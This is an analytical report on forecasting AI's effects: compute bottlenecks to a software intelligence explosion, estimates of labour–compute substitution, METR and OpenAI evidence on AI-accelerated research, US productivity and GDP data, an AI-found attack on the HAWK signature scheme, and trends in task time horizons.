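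But all the data come from years when computing power was growing, so researchers could run more and larger experiments each year and pick the easy ideas at each new scale. To correct for this, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2. The threshold lies inside that range, so the answer depends on how large the correction should be.

There are decent reasons to think fixed hardware would limit AI research only slightly. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. AIs doing the research could also catch mistakes before a run starts and stop hopeless runs early.

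Another obstacle is that a new model can take months to train. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut the training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for making the model better. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing. In their model, the quality of algorithms A improves at the rate

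dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

Here K is the computing available for research and L is research labour, whether from people or AI. The number φ describes how past discoveries affect the rate of new ones, λ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at once, and θ sets the overall speed. F is the same kind of production function as before, with an elasticity of substitution σ between computing and labour.

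If σ is above 1, algorithms improve explosively when φ + λ > 1, which is the same condition as r > 1 because r = λ/(1−φ). If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing limits research effort, and an explosion requires φ > 1. Discoveries would then make further discoveries so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so in their model a software explosion is a serious possibility only if σ is at least 1.

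They estimated σ from what companies bought. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should respond by buying a lot more computing per researcher. In the equation, w is the wage and p is the price of computing:

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each company has its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the result. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which indicates that labour and computing are strong substitutes.

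Whitfill and Wu then tried a second specification, because a company with a larger model may need larger experiments to improve it. They replaced research computing with the number of near-frontier experiments it can support, which is a constant times the ratio of research computing to training computing. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

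The difference is enormous if AI multiplies research labour while the number of chips and the size of frontier models stay fixed. With equal weights on the two inputs, research effort would grow by these factors:

| Increase in research labour | Research effort at σ = 2.58 | Research effort at σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 4.6 | 1 |
| 100-fold | 35 | 1 |

The same set of purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, computing becomes 10 times cheaper, and a company hires 10 times as many researchers. It also buys 1,000 times as much computing for research, and its models now take 1,000 times as much computing to train.

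Each researcher now has 100 times as much computing, in response to a tenfold fall in its price, which gives an elasticity of 2. But a frontier-sized experiment now costs 100 times as much, because it takes 1,000 times as much computing at a tenth of the price. The company can run only as many of these experiments as it used to, so each researcher has a tenth as many. A tenfold fall in response to a 100-fold price rise gives an elasticity of 0.5. The two calculations describe the same company and differ only in whether they count computing or frontier-sized experiments as the input.

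There is evidence against both specifications. If the version with ordinary computing were right, adding the size of frontier models to the regression shouldn't change its estimate of 2.58, but the estimate changes completely. One alternative way of calculating computing prices lowers the estimate to 0.89, which would make labour and computing weak complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives an estimate of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1.

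The version with frontier experiments has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

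Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The ratio of experiments to training would then be nine to one rather than one to three, although the two figures may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

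### A model of recursive self-improvement

Whitfill and Wu also contributed to a broader model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without any growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. AI that can do all of AI research would not guarantee this, because ideas might become harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them.

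The model has three kinds of feedback loop:

- Better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find.
- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- More capable AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data.

The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly speeds up further discoveries by 0.4 percent. Suppose it also raises capability by 2 percent, and each percent of capability speeds up discoveries by 0.35 percent. The combined strength of these two loops is 0.4 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.1. Since this is above 1, progress accelerates even if the loop through money adds nothing.

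A total above 1 may not last. People become a bottleneck if AI still lacks the judgement for some part of research. Computing power can run short, since developers need it to test ideas, run AI researchers and train new models. Capability may also depend on data that better algorithms can't replace.

AI could also be much better at improving some algorithms than others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computing. If AI reduced one process's share to zero, the total would only halve, and progress would stall until AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI progress may accelerate on tasks that a computer can check, such as optimizing code, well before it does on the broader work that matters for the economy.

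Their rough calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They conclude that acceleration sustains itself if one extra point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high.

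However, the 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year while research effort also triples. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates of algorithmic progress. Changing only that number moves the threshold a long way:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
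| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough to reach the threshold, so the calibration is weak evidence that AI was below it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the gain per point has probably also been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### How much AI already helps

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and that the true multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3.

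thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speed-up. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this number very uncertain.

If that is right, software progress must have more than doubled in speed. Across the industry, the computing used for training has grown 4- to 5-fold a year and algorithms have improved about 3-fold a year, so computing has contributed somewhat more than half of the total growth. If Anthropic was typical and its computing grew no faster than before, its software had to improve roughly three times as fast to double the overall pace.

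This suggests that AI labour can replace some computing, but Anthropic's computing kept growing, so it doesn't test what happens on fixed hardware. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work and has little confidence in this conclusion. In the public report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

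The result also depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the benchmark speed-up is a factor of 1.9 in METR's main analysis, between 1.1 and 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on an internal version of the Epoch index since August 2025, while Epoch estimates that the field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024.

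Researchers' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using its best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Taken at face value, that doubling would pass the 15 percent threshold if the newer model scored no more than about five points higher. But METR regards these quick polls as very weak evidence, and a gain in one person's productivity is not an equal gain in the company's. If a team spends half its time coding and AI makes coding instant, the team can at most double its pace unless the rest of the work speeds up too. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar point about measuring progress by how much code engineers produce.

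OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher at the company would give up 30 percent of the team's computing to keep the best coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. Losing 30 percent of the computing should slow a team's progress by at most about 30 percent. On that assumption, the agents make the team at most 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. This is well below the speedups people report when asked directly about their productivity, though the respondents may not have thought the trade through, and three months is a short time.

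OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish real research tasks without help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

METR's own tests suggest faster progress. In its original set, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Progress is clearest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but OpenAI's researchers give agents messier work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between the two kinds of task is growing,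 so forecasts built on benchmarks overestimate what AI can do in a laboratory. The warning seems fair, although OpenAI notes that its staff may also be giving agents different tasks as the models improve.

The remaining human contribution is mostly judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. At OpenAI, agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of those that involve launching one. OpenAI's researchers credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one said an agent had suggested important ideas. If judgement is the scarce input, people are the bottleneck for now, and chips may become the main limit only once AI can judge which experiments are worth running.

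### What would decide between the two specifications

Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing for experiments. Companies could reduce the cost by varying AI labour instead of human labour. They could spend even less by asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

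Doubling the labour is probably too small a change to reveal much about σ. With equal weights, it raises research effort by a factor of 1.41 if σ is 1 and 1.47 if σ is 2.58, a difference too small for a manager to notice. Ten times the labour raises research effort by a factor of 3.2 if σ is 1 and 4.6 if σ is 2.58.

The experiment should also vary the size of the model that each team has to improve, because the two specifications predict different effects. Suppose the model takes ten times as much compute to train. If frontier experiments are the relevant input, a team of the same size will need ten times as much experimental compute to make the same proportional improvement. If ordinary compute is the relevant input, the team will need no more than before. A result in between, such as three times as much, would mean that small experiments can partly replace large ones.

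The answer could change as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers' ability to predict large experiments from small ones stays constant. AI that got much better at this could learn more with the same chips, so companies would need to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models.

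## Which measures have tracked AI's effects so far

Forecasters usually use one of three measures to judge how much AI will change the world: how well models score on tests, how much computing power is available to train and run them, or how much people use them. All three rose quickly up to late 2026, so we can start to compare them with what has happened outside the AI companies.

### Test scores and productivity

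The rise in capability is easiest to see in mathematics. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

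The US economy changed much less. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The next table compares this growth with the mathematics scores and two of Epoch AI's measures of computing.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier | From about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months |
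| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre | Doubles every 7 months |
| Capacity of AI chips to run agents | 4.6-fold in a year |
| US output per hour | Up 2.1% in a year |

The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, and has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019. Growth of 2.1 percent is therefore faster than the 2007–2019 average but no faster than the average since late 2019, a period that began three years before ChatGPT came out.

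The 2.1 percent figure may be slightly too low because the Bureau published it before the government raised its estimate of economic growth for the quarter. The higher estimate would add roughly 0.2 or 0.3 points. The figure also covers only the months up to September, so it can't include any effect of the Riemann proof.

Some economists see a revival in productivity growth. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* put the underlying trend at 2.5 percent in early 2026, the strongest since the boom of 1997 to 2005. But it also described AI adoption as limited, with early signs of benefit at a few large firms outside the technology sector. If that is right, AI probably doesn't explain most of the revival.

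The job market shows no clear effect of AI either. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that employers cut only 6,000 jobs that month. Unemployment was low partly because the labour force had shrunk by about a million people in a year, which economists suggest was due to retirements and tighter immigration. The Tribune reports that workers' share of business output fell to 53 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. The share had been falling for many years before language models existed, although machines replacing people would also be expected to lower it.

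One explanation is that test scores are a poor guide to how well a model can do a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a trial of six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which score highest on its capabilities index. Epoch is a single research group with unusual work, so the result may not apply to other workplaces, such as an insurance office.

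### Growth from building data centres

Economic growth figures look more impressive than productivity figures. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the government raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent, partly because of investment in AI. That rate is annualized, meaning the economy would grow 4.3 percent if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year. It grew about 1.1 percent during the quarter.

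But growth from building data centres is an effect of spending on AI, and would appear even if the AI turned out to be useless. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. GDP would rise by the same amount even if the company never switched the computers on. The effects of using AI enter the figures later, when customers pay to use the computers or get more done by using them.

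Business spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8 percent in the third quarter, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026), but much of the money went abroad. 牛 (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, calculates that trade took 3.21 percentage points off growth, and links this to the chips and servers that American data centres buy from Asia and Mexico. The building boom therefore adds less to American GDP than the amount invested.

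Consumer spending, which grew at a 4.2 percent rate, is linked to the boom. Khaleej Times reports that most of the increase came from richer households, whose wealth had grown with the stock market. To the extent that hopes for AI raised share prices, this spending reflects what investors expect AI to do in the future.

The extra 0.9 points are harder to classify. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that the upgrade to investment came mainly from new software price figures. If software costs less than statisticians thought, the same spending buys more of it, and measured output goes up. Cheaper software could be a real effect of AI that writes code, but a revised price index doesn't show why prices changed.

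Output per hour is a better measure of what AI does than total output, because a construction boom adds working hours as well as output. It is still imperfect, because it also rises when companies buy ordinary machinery or respond to strong demand by working their existing staff harder.

### A broken signature scheme and 90,000 songs a day

National figures average over millions of activities, so they can hide large effects in particular fields. One such effect occurred in cryptography in July 2026.

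HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), its designers wanted it to stay secure against quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

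Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much better cryptographic attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000 in usage costs. The researcher who worked with it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together, and after one dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work.

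The idea relied on a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. For the smallest version of the scheme, it cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys were still safe in practice, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, which removed much of its appeal.

Anthropic sent HAWK's designers the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day. A single finding ended HAWK's candidacy as a standard within two months of the designers receiving it.

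The attack on HAWK could have this effect because NIST's public review process, which invites outsiders to look for flaws before anyone relies on a scheme, was ready to act on it. The attack runs entirely on a computer, so the designers could check it easily, and they had the authority to withdraw the scheme. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to replace any products. Acting on the same finding might have taken years if the scheme had already been built into millions of phones.

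Mythos Preview also produced a second result at about the same cost, an attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened from 10 rounds to 7. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. No software had to change, because the attack is still far from practical and doesn't work on the full cipher. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

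The HAWK and AES results came from the same model at about the same cost, but only the HAWK result changed anyone's plans. Part of the reason is that the HAWK attack was more damaging. But the AES work also shows that checking results can become the scarce input, as Anthropic expects to happen in cryptography generally.

In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the music streaming service Deezer reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or about 33 million a year. These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days, but only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

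Even AI-generated music's small share of streams overstates how much people listen to it. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of streams of AI-generated music in 2025 were fraudulent, typically because someone used software to play tracks and collect royalties. If that rate still held, real people listening to AI-generated music would account for as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

The number of songs AI can make has been a very poor predictor of its effect on music. Listeners already had far more songs than they could hear, and AI does not increase their limited attention.

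Comparing uploads with streams is somewhat unfair because a day's uploads compete with decades of older music, so new human recordings would also have a much smaller share of streams than of uploads. Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so many listeners never come across them. The low share of streams could therefore reflect listeners' taste or Deezer's rules. Deezer could test this by recommending some of these tracks, without a label, to a random group of listeners, though its customers might object.

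### Computing power across countries

Computing power is a popular predictor because outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI counts the cooling units on a data centre's roof in satellite pictures, works out how much heat they can remove, and infers how many chips are inside.

In November 2026, Epoch AI used this method on Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the bottleneck in China is chips, not electricity.

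Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. That is a much shorter lag than a 14-fold gap in computing power would suggest if computing power were all that mattered.

Part of the explanation is that little can be inferred about a country from one site. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. Horinger would be less than 2 percent of that. About a million of these are in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely, so a count of chips in China would miss them.

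The national gap is still very wide. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, summarizes the institute's comparison along with several others:

| Measure | United States compared with China |
|---|---|
| Computing for training AI | About 16 times as much |
| Infrastructure spending by the largest technology companies in 2026 | About 7.5 times as much |
| Capability of the best models | About 6.5 months ahead |
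| People's choice between the top two models in March 2026 | American model preferred about 56% of the time |
| Tokens processed on OpenRouter | Chinese models often at the top |

The 56 percent comes from Arena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Its ratings work like Elo ratings in chess. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. A 39-point lead implies an expected score of about 0.56. Heffernan describes this gap as 2.7 percent, but a percentage of a rating has no clear meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

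The Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give the United States a lead of about 13 months over China. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. If so, American computing power is also improving Chinese models. China rejects the accusation that its companies do this aggressively and maliciously. Whether or not distillation is the cause, computing power correctly predicts which country leads but overstates the size of the lead.

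It does worse at predicting use. OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers send requests to many models. Heffernan attributes the popularity of Chinese models there to their low prices and open weights, which let anyone download and run them. Customers don't give up much capability, because Epoch AI finds that the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

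OpenRouter's figures cover only part of the market, however. They don't include usage by a bank that buys directly from OpenAI, or by a factory that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers. Tokens are also a poor measure of value, because people can use them carelessly when they are cheap.

Forecasts based on computing power also depend on how it is measured. The usual measure, peak operations per second, leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, both of which matter a great deal for running agents. When Epoch accounted for them, it found that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured the usual way had grown only 2.6-fold.

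None of this measures what the two countries have gained from AI in income, science or military strength. With only two countries near the frontier, no statistical method could separate the effect of chips from the effects of price, distillation and export controls.

### Studies that relate better models to results

Forecasts of AI's economic effect vary widely. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add 0.9 to 1.6 percent to GDP over a decade, and Dario Amodei, who thinks it could enable growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. At 10 percent a year, an economy would grow by about 160 percent over a decade.

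A good way to narrow this range would be to measure how much results improve as models improve. Few studies seem to have done this. Ali Merali reviewed the research in late 2025 and found little rigorous evidence on how a model's capability affects the output of professionals who use it.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment that directly measured AI's effect on professional work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, which took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of thirteen language models or no AI, and paid them double for work that experts graded highly.

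People with any of the models earned 81 percent more per minute before bonuses than people without one, and their work was better. The differences between models were much smaller. A tenfold increase in training compute cut the time per task by 6.3 percent. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would cut it by about 12 percent, letting someone finish about 14 percent more tasks per hour.

In this experiment, having a model at all mattered far more than having a better one. This suggests that adoption predicts AI's effects better than capability does, at least for short tasks people do with a chatbot.

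Merali also finds that each year of progress in AI cuts the time per task by 8 percent, and attributes 56 percent of this to more computing and the rest to better algorithms. This estimate is less secure because Merali counts people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the 8 percent may reflect the benefit of having any model. And although the study assigned models to people at random, newer models also tend to have more training compute, so it is hard to separate the effects of computing and algorithms with only thirteen models.

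Models with more training compute did better work on their own, but when people used them, the quality of the finished work did not improve from one generation to the next. Merali suggests that people stop once the result is good enough. If that is common, a company could buy a much better model and see hardly any difference until it changed how its staff worked.

The benefits were also much smaller for tasks that involved several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Total earnings rose by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but by only $0.34 on these tasks, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants had only a simple chat window, while today's agents can do such steps themselves, so newer systems probably add more than the experiment measured.

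Merali extrapolates the results to a gain of about 20 percent in US productivity over ten years, or 1.8 percent a year. In the national figures so far, productivity is growing only 0.6 percentage points faster than it did between 2007 and 2019.

Part of the gap comes from the difference between experiments and ordinary work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI usually raises productivity on a task by 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies, but by 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces. The rest depends on how much work people do with AI. Suppose it makes people 25 percent more productive at the tasks they use it for:

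| Share of all work done with AI | Gain in total output per hour | Gain per year, if spread over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 2.7% |

A gain of 0.25 percent a year would be hard to distinguish from the economy's ordinary fluctuations, while a gain of 2.7 percent would be obvious. The official figures are therefore compatible with AI being very useful for a small share of work, but they are evidence against large gains across half of all work.

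*Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracked daily use of language models around three releases in early 2025. Customers adopted the new models quickly, and demand settled within a few weeks. But they did not always choose the model with the better score. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 60.4 percent on a programming test on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9 percent, and the paper suggests that branding or a good fit with particular coding tools may explain why demand for a model persists. The data cover only three months and part of the market.

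*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* argues that the usual benchmarks predict economic effects badly because they test the wrong things. Its own benchmarks, built around economic tasks, are better than general tests at predicting models' scores on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations. This is useful, but GDPval is also a test, so the result doesn't show whether either set of scores predicts revenue or output.

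### Lags and the effect of spending

Even a good predictor of AI's effects will look bad if it is tested before those effects have had time to appear. Software developers can switch to a new model within weeks. Companies are slower, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, and *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) gives some of the reasons: a company has to connect the system to its existing software, check its work and settle who is liable for mistakes.

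That paper treats the speed of adoption as separate from capability. In a simple version, companies each year close a fixed share of the gap between what they do with AI and what they could do. After three years, they reach 88 percent of the potential if they close half the gap each year, but only 27 percent if they close a tenth. The same models would then look about three times as useful in the first case as in the second. Models also keep improving, so the potential grows while companies are still catching up.

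A second difficulty is that money both improves models and helps them reach more users. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This computing can train better models or serve more customers. A company with that much money can also afford salespeople, free trials and engineers who help customers get started.

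Suppose that a developer's reach depends on both its models' capability and its spending:

reach = b·capability + c·spending

If a study leaves out spending, it will estimate the effect of capability as b + c·d, where b is the true effect of capability, c is the effect of spending, and d is the average increase in spending for each extra unit of capability. With b = 0.2, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the estimate is 0.7, which is 3.5 times the true effect. Reach also affects capability, because revenue from customers pays for the next round of chips.

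Comparisons over time cannot easily show which measure tracks AI's effects, because capability, computing power and use have all risen almost continuously since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Each will correlate closely with anything else that has grown. Productivity data since then covers only about sixteen quarters, and wars, tariffs and interest rates also affected productivity in that period.

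Adoption is most closely connected to the economic results, but the comparison favors it because use is already partly an effect of AI. People usually keep using a product because it helps them. A forecaster who knew how much work people would do with AI in 2030 would have solved most of the problem of predicting AI's effects, but would still need a better measure than songs uploaded or tokens processed.

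Merali's experiment used random assignment, which keeps differences in spending from confounding the results, so it is more informative than its size suggests. A longer version could give whole companies either an older or a newer model for a year, and give half the companies in each group engineers to help reorganize work around it. If the newer model made a difference only in companies that had the engineers' help, even high capability scores would predict economic effects badly until companies had reorganized.

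## How forecasts should combine capability, resources and context

Most forecasts of advanced AI project a single quantity, such as the length of task that models can complete or the computing used to train them. Anyone who wants to know what AI will do to hospitals or banks then has to guess how that quantity turns into influence. Each of the main methods contains its own guess:

| Method | What it projects | What it assumes about influence |
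|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Capability on a set of tests | People will give models similar work, with enough computing and access |
| Compute-centred models | Training compute and software efficiency | Enough of both will produce the capability, and use will follow |
| Economic growth models | Output, investment and automation | AI takes over the tasks it can do once the equipment exists |
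| Expert panels | Dates and probabilities | Whatever each panellist has in mind |

### Extending the trend in task length

The best-known trend is METR's, which tracks the 50 percent time horizon of AI models. This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. To estimate it, METR times people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. A model with a four-hour horizon may itself work for more or less than four hours, and it may fail at some shorter tasks.

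METR (2026) found that the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on tasks that have checkable answers. Starting from 27 hours, the two rates soon give very different forecasts:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
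|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 89 hours | 291 hours |
| 3.6 months | 272 hours | About 2,700 hours |

After two years, the tasks would take a person about seven working weeks at the slower rate and more than a year at the faster one.

However, the difficulty added by a tenfold increase in task length depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, but it can't explain the recent speed of progress, because the best models' horizon had already passed 30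 minutes by early 2025.

The trend also comes mostly from work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. Some of METR's new tests require judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The October success rates for research tasks inside OpenAI imply a 50 percent horizon of between two and three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tests. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, and OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times. The horizon is also very sensitive to the success rate, since doubling the length of a task lowered the agents' success rate by only 11 percentage points.

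Even a perfectly measured time horizon would leave out resources and context. On AISI's security tasks, using twenty times as many tokens made the horizon six or seven times as long. A model with a horizon of a thousand hours would have little influence on a bank that only let it draft letters.

### Projecting computing power and output

Compute-centred models forecast AI capabilities from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It measures how much training compute would give the same result with some fixed year's software. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute a given capability requires, then works out when developers will have it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's well-known report used this method, with the human brain as a guide to the requirement, and arrived at a median of 2050.

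As an illustration, suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. The required amounts below are invented:

| Effective compute needed, relative to today | Years at 12-fold growth | Years at 3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| A million times as much | 5.6 | 12.6 |
| A billion times as much | 8.3 | 18.9 |

At 12-fold annual growth, a thousandfold error in the estimated requirement moves the forecast date by less than three years. The same error moves the date much further if growth is slower, so the forecast depends heavily on whether companies can keep buying more chips and finding better methods. Forecasting from computing power alone is also risky, because it would have missed the recent speed-up that METR found at Anthropic.

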